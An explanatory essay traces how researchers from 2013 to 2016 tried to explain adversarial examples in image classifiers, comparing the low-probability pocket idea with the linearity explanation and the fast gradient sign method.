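# Why Adversarial Examples Exist: The Low-Probability Pocket and Linearity Explanations, 2013 to 2016

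## What did the first experiments find that needed explaining?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. The input is usually an image. A classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed list of categories, labels a photograph correctly. Someone then changes the pixels too slightly for a person to see, and the classifier gives the altered copy a different and often absurd label. Engineers worry that an attacker could use this against a self-driving car or a malware detector. The effect is also a theoretical puzzle, because these models are otherwise very accurate.

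The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the first publications on deliberately fooling classifiers to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the messages. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and found that deep neural networks fail under far smaller changes to their inputs than anyone expected.

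Researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since. In 2013, Szegedy and his colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are very rare and yet lie close to nearly every input, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) instead attributed them to the nearly linear way in which neural networks respond to their inputs. Goodfellow and Szegedy had also worked on the 2013 paper. Both explanations started from the same measurements, and understanding those requires some vocabulary.

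### Images as points

A computer stores a grey image as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 pixels by 28, so each one is a list of 784 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 784 numbers fix a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, and the photographs used in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) were points in a space of 146,523 dimensions.

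Changing an image moves its point. The change, or perturbation, is another list of numbers, r, which the attacker adds to the image pixel by pixel. Two common measures of its size are the L2 norm and the max norm. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8 (0.1 times the square root of 784, the number of pixels). Turning one pixel from black to white gives a max norm of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 norm of only 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but acknowledge that neither matches human perception exactly.

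The 2013 experiments measured distortion, which is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. This is a kind of average change per pixel, so it can be compared between images of different sizes. For the uniform shift above, the distortion is 0.1.

A classifier turns a point into a set of scores, one for each category, and picks the category with the highest. A function called softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities:

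pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of category i. Somewhere between a region of points labelled "3" and a region labelled "7" the two scores tie. The set of all such points, where the classifier switches from one label to another, is the decision boundary.

The simplest classifier of this kind is softmax regression. For each category, it multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total to softmax. The scores are linear in the pixels, so the boundary between any two categories is flat and the nearest point on the other side is easy to find. If a two-category classifier decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, and the shortest path is parallel to the weight vector w. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) later used this fact in an attack. A deep network stacks many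 such linear steps with a simple nonlinear function after each, so its boundary can bend. No formula gives the distance to that boundary, so the nearest point has to be found by searching.

The search uses a tool from training. A loss function measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. It is near zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Many training procedures also add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to keep the model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. In the 2013 experiments the penalty was λΣwᵢ²/k, where k is the number of units in the layer and λ sets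 the strength of the penalty.

Backpropagation can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. The result is the input gradient, the direction in image space in which the loss rises fastest.

### The 2013 search

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would make a classifier give an image x some wrong label l of their choosing. Stated that way the problem is too hard to solve exactly, because the requirement that the label be l is all or nothing and gives a search no hint of whether it is getting closer. So they replaced the requirement with a loss. Their method looks for the perturbation r that minimizes

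c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

subject to every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1. The first term charges for the size of the change. The second is small when the classifier believes the altered image belongs to category l. The pixel limits keep the result a legitimate image.

To minimize the sum they used L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine that estimates from its recent steps how the function curves, and so needs fewer steps than gradient descent. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalized. If c is too high, the best r is close to zero and the label never changes. If it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. One therefore repeats the minimization with different values and keeps the highest c at which the attack still works. The paper specifies the minimum c, which does not fit its own formula. Tabacof and Valle attached the constant to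 the loss term instead, where the lowest workable value is the right one. Their procedure starts from a tiny constant and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly halves the interval between a value that fails and one that succeeds, starting each new search from the last successful perturbation.

The L-BFGS search is slow. On a 2015 laptop, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed more than two seconds per image for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for one network trained on small colour photographs. The search can also miss the smallest perturbation, because a deep network's loss has many local minima and the search may settle in a poor one. DeepFool, the method Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed, found somewhat smaller perturbations on the same networks, about 11% of the image's length compared with 12% in one case and 20% compared with 25% in another.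 The distances reported in 2013 are therefore upper limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Four results of the 2013 work constrain any explanation.

### Every image had one nearby

For every network and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example close by. One of their networks was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose images at random, without selecting for successes, and got AlexNet to label each altered copy "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They also attacked a network with about a billion adjustable weights, which its makers had trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube. A car detector built on that network no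 longer recognized the altered cars.

On MNIST the distances were larger. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues repeated most of this part of the work in *Persistent Classification* (2024), using 300 adversarial examples per network. The table shows their figures beside the originals. The number after each network gives the units in its hidden layers, the layers between the pixels and the scores.

| Model (MNIST) | Test error, 2013 | Average distortion, 2013 | Average distortion, 2024 |
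|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 0.123 |
| Softmax regression, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 0.178 |
| Softmax regression, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 0.278 |
| Deep network, 100 and 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0.086 |
| Deep network, 200 and 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Softmax on an autoencoder, 400 | 1.9% | 0.086 | not repeated |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The 2024 distortions are 1.3 to 2 times as large as those from 2013, perhaps because the networks used a different nonlinear function and a slightly different weight decay. The search still succeeded on all of them. The 2024 work also tested MNIST networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters and had not been measured on MNIST in 2013. Those networks needed distortions of 0.09 to 0.12. For photographs, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial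 Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) reports an average distortion of 0.0107 over 112 images for the same attack on VGG16, another well-known ImageNet network.

Describing the distortions as "too small to see" is fair for photographs but overstated for digits. Tabacof and Valle also found that their distortions were larger and easier to see on MNIST than on ImageNet.

### Random noise did far less

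Szegedy and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would cause errors in the networks by adding Gaussian noise, a random amount for each pixel drawn from a bell curve. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a distortion of about 0.1, so it can be compared directly with the adversarial perturbations.

The two deep MNIST networks made no errors on the training images, either clean or with noise of 0.1, but deliberate changes of about 0.06 had fooled them on every image. Noise of 0.3, about five times as large as the deliberate changes, raised their error rates only to 5% and 4.3%. It raised the error rate of the lightly penalized softmax regression from 6.7% on clean training images to 15.6%.

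The most striking comparison used noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white. The noise made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier got 51% of them right, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The paper does not name the model behind the 51%, so this result is best treated as an illustration, with the argument resting on the other figures. Whether a small change causes an error depends far more on its direction than on its size.

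### They fooled models they were not made for

Each network could plausibly have had its own weaknesses, caused by its random starting weights and the particular images it was trained on. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues tried the images they had altered to fool one MNIST model on the others. An adversarial example made for one model is said to transfer if it also fools another.

Adversarial images transferred between models, but unevenly. Images made for the deep network with layers of 200 fooled the one with layers of 100 in 20.3% of cases, while the reverse rate was only 6.6%. Images made for the lightly penalized softmax regression fooled the two deep networks in only 2% and 3.9% of cases. Those made for the heavily penalized softmax regression fooled the same two networks nearly half the time, but they also had more than twice the distortion. The amount of distortion alone does not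 explain the higher rate, since random noise with twice the distortion of these images had caused errors of at most 5%.

But all these models had been trained on the same 60,000 images, so they might have learned the same accidental patterns. The researchers therefore split the training set into two halves with no shared images. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, then altered the test images, which none of the networks had seen. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. The next table gives each network's error on images altered to fool it and on images altered to fool the other two, first with the original perturbations and then with the same perturbations scaled to a distortion of 0.1.

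| Test images altered to fool | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (layers of 100 and 100, first half) | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B (layers of 123 and 456, first half) | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C (layers of 100 and 100, second half) | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| none (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, stretched | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
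| B, stretched | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, stretched | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| none (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for A raise C's error modestly, from about 2% to 5.9%. Enlarging them slightly in the same direction raises it to 43%, while noise of equal size leaves it at 2.7%. A perturbation calculated from A alone therefore causes errors in C, which was trained on the other half of the data. This is hard to reconcile with overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its own training images.

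It was less clear how far the result extended beyond digits. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) tested deep networks on ImageNet and found relatively little transfer between them compared with the earlier MNIST work, at least for the smallest possible perturbations.

### Linear models failed too

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes the output of a deep network as a highly nonlinear function of its input, but its attack also worked on models with no hidden layers. Half of the MNIST models in its first table are softmax regression, and the attack reduced all of these to 0% accuracy.

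The linear classifier with light weight decay needed an average distortion of 0.062, which falls between the figures for the two deep networks. Stronger weight decay pushed the adversarial examples further away. The authors set λ to 1, a value they call extremely high, to see whether the attack would still work. It did, at an average distortion of 0.14, but by then the model was misclassifying one test digit in five. When Bell and colleagues repeated the experiment, the linear models were harder to fool than the deep ones, so the near-equality found in 2013 may be partly due to details of training. In both sets of figures, every linear model could still be fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues later complained that people kept treating the problem as a flaw of deep networks when linear classifiers had it as well.

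### The puzzle

The deep MNIST networks correctly classified about 98.4% of test digits, which they had not seen in training. Such a score seems to guarantee that they will also classify slightly altered versions of those digits correctly. Szegedy and colleagues describe the assumption behind this: a very small change to a picture does not change what it shows, so a model that has learned the category should give the altered picture the same label. Many older methods build in this smoothness, and people had assumed that deep networks acquired it in training.

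The experiments contradicted that. A network could classify almost every test image correctly and still misclassify a slightly altered version of each one. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" ends by asking how both could be true of one model. It offers an answer only as a possible explanation and says that how often adversarial examples occur was not known.

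## What did it mean to call adversarial examples rare but dense pockets?

Szegedy and colleagues offered this possible explanation in one sentence of their 2013 paper's closing discussion. They suggested that adversarial examples form a set of "extremely low probability", so a test set never or rarely contains one. They added that the set is nevertheless "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies near virtually every test image. They left the question of how often adversarial examples occur to future research.

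The word "pockets" comes from an earlier passage in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" that introduces the paper's search method. The paper describes the search as, "in some sense", an efficient way to move through the manifold (a smooth surface, possibly of many dimensions) that the network represents. It describes adversarial examples as low-probability pockets in this manifold and says that sampling at random around a given image is a poor way to find them. It does not define the manifold further or describe the shape of a pocket.

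Later writers often took "the manifold" to mean the data manifold, the thin part of image space where researchers think natural images lie. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, even put "pockets in the data manifold" in quotation marks, although the original does not include the word "data". A pocket inside the data manifold would consist of images that could occur naturally, whereas the original remark also fits altered images that no camera would produce.

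The description of adversarial examples as rare but dense pockets is specific enough to check, but it is not a theory. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call it a simple analogy with no detailed explanation behind it.

### Two meanings of "low probability"

The two passages use "probability" in different senses. In the closing discussion, it is the chance that a naturally occurring image, such as a photograph or a handwritten digit, is an adversarial example. In the pocket passage, it is the chance that adding random noise to a particular image produces an adversarial example. A region of image space could be rare in one sense and common in the other.

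Test accuracy gives only an upper limit on the chance that a natural image is adversarial. A network that misclassifies 1.6% of test digits probably mislabels about 1.6% of all digits from the same source, and any naturally occurring adversarial examples must be among those errors. Even if none of the 10,000 MNIST test digits were adversarial, the true probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a set that common would be missing from about one such test set in twenty. Never observing an adversarial example therefore does not show that the probability is zero. The noise experiments of 2013 concern the other sense of low probability, and they also produced a few errors.

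Critics have sometimes addressed a third question, how common mistakes are across image space as a whole. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a list of misconceptions for the website KDnuggets, calls it a myth that adversarial examples occur in small pockets. His evidence is a network that classified roughly 70% of random noise images as horses with high confidence. This shows that mistakes fill much of image space, but the noise images are far from any photograph, and the 2013 remark was about the space immediately around one.

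### A classifier built on the rational numbers

A rational number is a ratio of two whole numbers, such as 3/4. The rational numbers are dense in the real numbers, which means that every interval, however short, contains one. The square root of 2 is irrational and begins 1.41421356. Cutting off its decimals after any digit gives a rational number, and keeping more digits gives one closer to the square root of 2.

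The rational numbers also have measure zero: they take up no length on the number line. One can list them all by ordering the fractions by the size of the numerator plus the denominator, then cover the first with an interval of length δ/2, the second with one of length δ/4, the third with one of length δ/8, and so on. The intervals cover every rational number, and their lengths add up to δ. Since δ can be as small as one likes, the total length of the rationals must be zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, a 2016 paper, includes the consequence that if a distribution has a density, like the bell curve, then any set whose members one can list in this way has probability zero.

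Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into an actual classifier. Its task is to separate positive numbers from negative ones, and it follows this rule:

- It labels x "+" if x is positive and irrational, or negative and rational.
- It labels x "−" if x is negative and irrational, or positive and rational.

The rule is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one except zero, which has no sign. If test numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve, each is irrational with probability one, so the classifier gets a perfect score. It correctly labels the square root of 2 "+", but changing the input to 1.4142, a shift of less than 0.00002, changes the label to "−". A smaller shift, to 1.41421356, does the same. There is no smallest adversarial perturbation, because for any that works, a smaller one also works.

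Random noise does not cause errors. Adding a random amount to the square root of 2 gives another irrational number with probability one, so the classifier still gives the right sign. It therefore has a perfect test score and is immune to random noise, yet has an error right beside every input, a combination that had seemed contradictory in 2013.

Such errors do not affect a test score because accuracy is an average, and a set of probability zero adds nothing to it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the 2013 paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he credits this point to an audience member. Shalizi agreed, but wished everyone "good luck proving that there is a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs".

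Real adversarial examples are different in other respects. Adding a small random amount to 1.4142 makes the classifier right again. The 2013 perturbations were much sturdier, and even the stretched versions always fooled the network they were made for. The rule's label also jumps at every point, so a search method like L-BFGS has no slope to follow.

Nobody could run the classifier on a computer either, because computers store numbers with a limited number of binary digits. All such numbers are rational, and the classifier would be wrong on every one except zero. Digital images similarly cannot form a dense set in the mathematical sense. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are finitely many possible images, each at some minimum distance from the others.

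### Why a network cannot behave this way

Even if pixels could take any value, a neural network could not produce labels like these. The network is a chain of weighted sums and simple functions such as max(0, y), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each step is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in its input produces only a small change in its output. A chain of continuous steps is also continuous, so the network's scores cannot jump.

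For a standard network one can say more, because its scores have a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. Suppose x′ is an adversarial example, and call the amount by which the wrong label's score exceeds the next highest its lead, g. If the lead has Lipschitz constant L, then at any other point x

lead(x) ≥ g − L‖x − x′‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as x is closer to x′ than g/L. Each adversarial example x′ is therefore surrounded by a ball of radius at least g/L in which every point gets the same wrong label.

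*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks that designers build to have a known Lipschitz constant, gives this radius in the form

radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Here the margin is the same as the lead, but L limits the change in the whole list of scores. The factor √2 appears because the lead is a difference between two scores. If the list moves by a distance d, one score can fall while the other rises, and their difference changes by at most √2 · d. Engineers use the formula to guarantee that the label will not change near a correctly classified image. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used the relation between margin and Lipschitz constant to calculate a minimum size for any perturbation that could fool a network. The derivation doesn't assume the label is correct, so it also applies to misclassified images.

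Both halves of the comparison with the rational numbers fail. A ball has positive volume, and Gaussian noise has some chance of landing in any ball, so the adversarial examples near an image cannot have probability zero under such noise. They cannot be dense either, because any correctly classified image that is not exactly on the decision boundary is surrounded by a ball in which every point gets the right label. Shalizi's joke about a countable set cannot be proved true for a network, because a network with one adversarial example has a whole ball of them, and a ball contains uncountably many points.

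A weaker version of the claim is still possible, because volume shrinks very quickly with radius in many dimensions. Halving the radius of a ball in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit leaves 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about one part in 10²³⁶. A region can therefore contain whole balls and still be so small that no feasible amount of random sampling would hit it. In this version, "probability zero" means "too small to matter in practice", and "dense" means "close to nearly every natural image". On this reading, the 2013 claim is that the mislabelled regions around natural images are small, numerous and scattered.

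The pocket claim can be tested. If the regions are small pockets, moving further in the direction that produced an adversarial example should soon bring back the right label, and so should a modest random nudge. A perturbation that reaches a pocket near one image should usually fail to reach one near a different image. Researchers soon began to measure the regions, and Serban and colleagues report an early finding that they were relatively large and locally continuous.

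### The Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues call the mappings that deep networks learn "fairly discontinuous" in their abstract, but they meant this loosely. In the body of the paper, they derive a finite Lipschitz bound, which limits how steep a network can be.

They worked layer by layer. A layer of weighted sums multiplies its input by a matrix, which can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most the matrix's largest singular value, a computable number. The function max(0, y) and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of the image, never move two inputs further apart, so each contributes a factor of at most 1. Multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives a bound for the network. For example, if one layer lengthens a perturbation at most 2.75 times and the next at most 10 times, the two together lengthen it at most 27.5 times.

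The table has the 2013 bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet that contain weights, with the product so far.

| Layer of AlexNet | Bound on the layer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
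| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Every layer has a bound above 1, and "Intriguing properties of neural networks" points out that instability could begin as early as the first layer. Together, the bounds would allow a change of length 1 in the image to change the scores by a length of about 793,000.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" warns that a large upper bound does not mean that adversarial examples exist, while a small one guarantees that they do not. The bound can be too large because it assumes the worst case at every layer at once. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product rule gives a bound of 4. But the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. In a real network, too, the direction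 that one layer stretches most need not be mapped to the direction that the next layer stretches most.

A rough calculation shows how loose the bound is. The attack on AlexNet had an average distortion of 0.0065, which over some 150,000 pixel values is an L2 distance of about 2.5. Suppose the right label led by 10 points, enough for softmax to give it a probability above 95% even if all 999 rivals trailed by exactly that much. An average slope of 4 points per unit of distance would erase that lead over the length of the attack. The bound, with the factor of √2, permits a slope of about 1.1 million. Assuming the same pixel scale throughout, it therefore guarantees the label only within a distance of 0.000009, some 280,000 times shorter than the attack's. A network with no adversarial examples near its images could have the same bound.

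Whether a Lipschitz constant counts as small depends on the size of the lead. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger but changes no labels, because the leads grow by the same factor. Conversely, *Lipschitz Thinking* cautions that a large lead is not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small.

Shalizi found the whole approach "not very persuasive" as an answer, partly because a Lipschitz constant is a global property. It covers all possible inputs, so one very steep spot far from any photograph is enough to make it large. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, call the 2013 product very conservative and calculate local constants instead, which limit how far the output can move from its value at a given image when the input stays within a chosen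 neighbourhood. They tighten the bounds partly by finding units that output zero throughout the neighbourhood and so pass no change on to the next layer. Their guarantees for AlexNet were orders of magnitude tighter than those from the global product. Local constants measure steepness better, but they still cannot show what shape the mislabelled regions have. A steep change in the scores could occur with either a flat boundary or a small pocket close to the image.

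### Missing causes

Tanay and Griffin asked why a deep network would ever learn a rule like their strange classifier's, and how the pockets would form. The 2013 paper does not answer these questions, but Shalizi's slides suggest part of an answer. Training rewards a network for its answers on a finite set of images, and even ten million images leave big gaps in a space with so many dimensions. Training does not reward small-scale continuity in those gaps, so on this view the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". This would explain why training fails to remove pockets, but not why they exist in the first place, let alone near almost every image, since a function that changes gently between the training images would fit those images just as well.

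The pocket picture also doesn't explain why different models share errors. If pockets were accidents of training, two networks trained on separate halves of the data should have them in different places, and a perturbation made for one should affect the other little more than random noise does. The transfer experiments found a much larger effect, especially with the stretched perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this especially surprising if adversarial examples are spread like the rational numbers, because separate models would then have to make mistakes at the same precise locations. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that their Lipschitz bounds were consistent with the blind spots they found but did not explain why the examples carried over to other networks and training sets.

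Later authors often explained the pockets by nonlinearity and credited the idea to the 2013 paper. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 of "speculative explanations" based on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but cited no one for them, and Goodfellow's list of myths includes the same idea. Tanay and Griffin said explicitly that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that high nonlinearity made the pockets possible.

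That goes further than the 2013 text, which never states that nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues do call a network's output highly nonlinear, but in a discussion of how deep networks generalize to images far from their training data. In the abstract, they attribute solutions with counter-intuitive properties to the networks' expressiveness, their ability to represent very complicated functions. The inference is still natural, since scattered pockets need a boundary that bends, and Goodfellow and Szegedy, who worked on both papers, may have heard it in conversation.

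If pockets do need nonlinearity, the 2013 experiments already contained a counterexample to the pocket explanation, because the attack also worked on softmax regression, whose boundaries are flat. If two images both get the label "3", so does every image on the straight line between them. All the images with that label therefore form a single region with flat sides. There are at most ten such regions, one per digit, so there are no scattered pockets. Tanay (2018), in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, makes the failure of linear classifiers his main objection to the rational-number idea.

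## How can a linear classifier be fooled by tiny changes?

The second explanation begins with softmax regression, whose adversarial examples the pocket explanation could not account for. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a classifier with a flat boundary can have adversarial examples simply because it adds up many inputs.

### Many small changes, one large total

Take a linear classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of its score w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes

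w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The second term does not depend on the image. Written out, it is w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ, with one product for each of the n pixels. Suppose the attacker may change no pixel by more than ε, which is a limit on the max norm. The attacker can then deal with each pixel separately. The most that pixel i can add to the score is ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker gets it by raising the pixel by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

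η = ε sign(w),

where sign turns each weight into +1, −1 or 0. (The 2014 paper leaves out the ε at this step, and Tanay and Griffin put it back when they restated the argument.) The score rises by

w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The sum of the weights' absolute values is their L1 norm, ‖w‖₁. If the n weights have an average absolute value of m, this sum is mn and the score shifts by εmn. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses the sign of every change.

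Andrej Karpathy's 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* has an example small enough to check by hand. The classifier has ten inputs, and each of its ten weights is +1 or −1. The original score is −3, which the classifier converts to a 5% probability of class 1. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 5 to the score, raising it to 2 and the probability to 88%.

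An MNIST digit has 784 inputs. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.25, each pixel contributes 0.025 and the whole image contributes 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6, though no pixel has moved by more than 0.25. A digit that scored +10 now scores −9.6. (An attacker who keeps pixels between 0 and 1 gets somewhat less, because a black background pixel cannot go any darker.)

The same formula gives the distance to the decision boundary. The smallest max-norm change that brings the score to zero is |w·x| / ‖w‖₁, or about 0.13 for the digit that scored +10. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) double this distance so that the changed input crosses the boundary. They call the high dimension of images "a potential cause" of adversarial examples.

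The dimension matters because the shift in the score, εmn, grows with n even when ε is fixed. With weights of the same size on the 146,523 inputs of Tabacof and Valle's photographs, an ε of 0.0013, a third of one brightness step, would shift the score by 19.6. This comparison assumes that the weights stay at 0.1 and that the score of the unaltered image does not grow with the number of inputs, an assumption that critics soon attacked.

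Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds to the signal that lines up best with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

### Why the limit applies to each pixel

Goodfellow and colleagues justified their choice of the max norm by the way cameras and files store images. A digital image usually has 8 bits per pixel, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. They argued that a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently if every pixel differs by less than this. The max norm expresses that condition directly, however many pixels there are, whereas the L2 length of the same per-pixel change grows with the number of pixels. A change of 1/255 in every pixel has an L2 length of 0.11 in an MNIST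 digit and 1.5 in one of Tabacof and Valle's photographs, although it is equally invisible to the sensor in both.

The size of the shift also depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) includes a lemma that gives the best perturbation of a linear function under each norm. Under an L2 limit of ε, the best perturbation is parallel to the weights and moves the score by ε‖w‖₂. With n weights of size m, this is εm√n, so four times as many inputs double the shift, whereas under the max norm they would quadruple it. The max-norm shift grows faster because the L2 length of the permitted change also increases with the number of inputs.

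If the difference between two images has a small max norm, they probably look alike, but they can also look alike when the max norm is large. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel. People would hardly notice, but for most images the change is large in any of the usual norms.

### The fast gradient sign method

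A deep network has no single list of weights from which an attacker could read off the best perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues used the input gradient instead. Close to an image x, a smooth loss J is approximately a linear function of the change:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + ∇ₓJ · η,

where ∇ₓJ is the input gradient. The first term is fixed, and the second has the same form as w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights. The argument for the linear classifier then carries over unchanged and gives

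η = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one pass of backpropagation, whereas the L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many. Unlike that search, it fixes the size of the change in advance and raises the loss for the correct label as much as it can, without aiming for a particular wrong label.

In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe FGSM as the single permitted step best aligned with the gradient. They warn that it works only to the extent that the gradient at x predicts the model's behavior nearby, which has to be tested experimentally for deep networks.

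For logistic regression the method is exact. This is the two-category version of softmax regression, with labels y = +1 and y = −1 and a score w·x + b. Its loss is

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)).

The softplus function ζ is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is −y·w multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so its sign is −y sign(w) at every image. Because ζ always increases, the loss is highest where y(w·x + b) is lowest, and that quantity is linear in the pixels. The sign step lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, the most that the limit allows. The step therefore maximizes the loss within the limit, even though the loss is curved and its linear approximation gives the wrong value. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives the exact worst-case perturbation of logistic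 regression for any norm.

With ten categories, this guarantee no longer holds, because the loss depends on nine differences between scores and one perturbation usually cannot shift all nine by the maximum amount. FGSM may therefore miss some adversarial examples even for softmax regression.

### Threes, sevens and ten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of them after FGSM with ε = 0.25. The sign of the gradient is −y sign(w), so the attack added one fixed pattern to every image of one digit and subtracted it from every image of the other. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no apparent connection between the pattern and 3s and 7s.

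They also attacked a shallow softmax classifier trained on all ten digits. With the same ε, its error rate was 99.9% and its average confidence, the probability it gave to the label it chose, was 79.3%. The high confidence is consistent with the linearity argument, since a large shift in the scores moves an image well past the decision boundary.

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, too large to justify by sensor precision. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued in a footnote that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes of this size, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The change is still large by the standards of 2013. Its distortion of 0.25 is about four times what L-BFGS needed on average against lightly penalized softmax regression. FGSM is quick, but it changes even pixels that hardly matter by the full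 ε.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, revisited the 3-versus-7 test and disputed how much it showed. They set the starting weights to the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained with a penalty on the L2 norm of the weights. At ε = 0.25 this model misclassified 59% of the altered digits, against 99% in the original test, but its error rate on unaltered digits was 4%, up from 1.6%. Both models had 784 inputs and faced the same attack, so how badly a linear classifier fails depends on the weights found in training as well as the number of inputs.

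Galloway and colleagues thought the 2014 pattern looked strange partly because it used only the gradient's signs, which changes a border pixel with a tiny weight as much as a pixel in the middle of the digit. When they used a perturbation based on the gradient's actual values, they got nearly the same error rate on their own model (58.9% against 59.1%) with less L2 distortion. A faint average 3 was visible in the altered 7s, and a faint average 7 in the altered 3s. They considered such images ambiguous even for people. If so, some of the 59% that the model got wrong are hard to count as adversarial examples.

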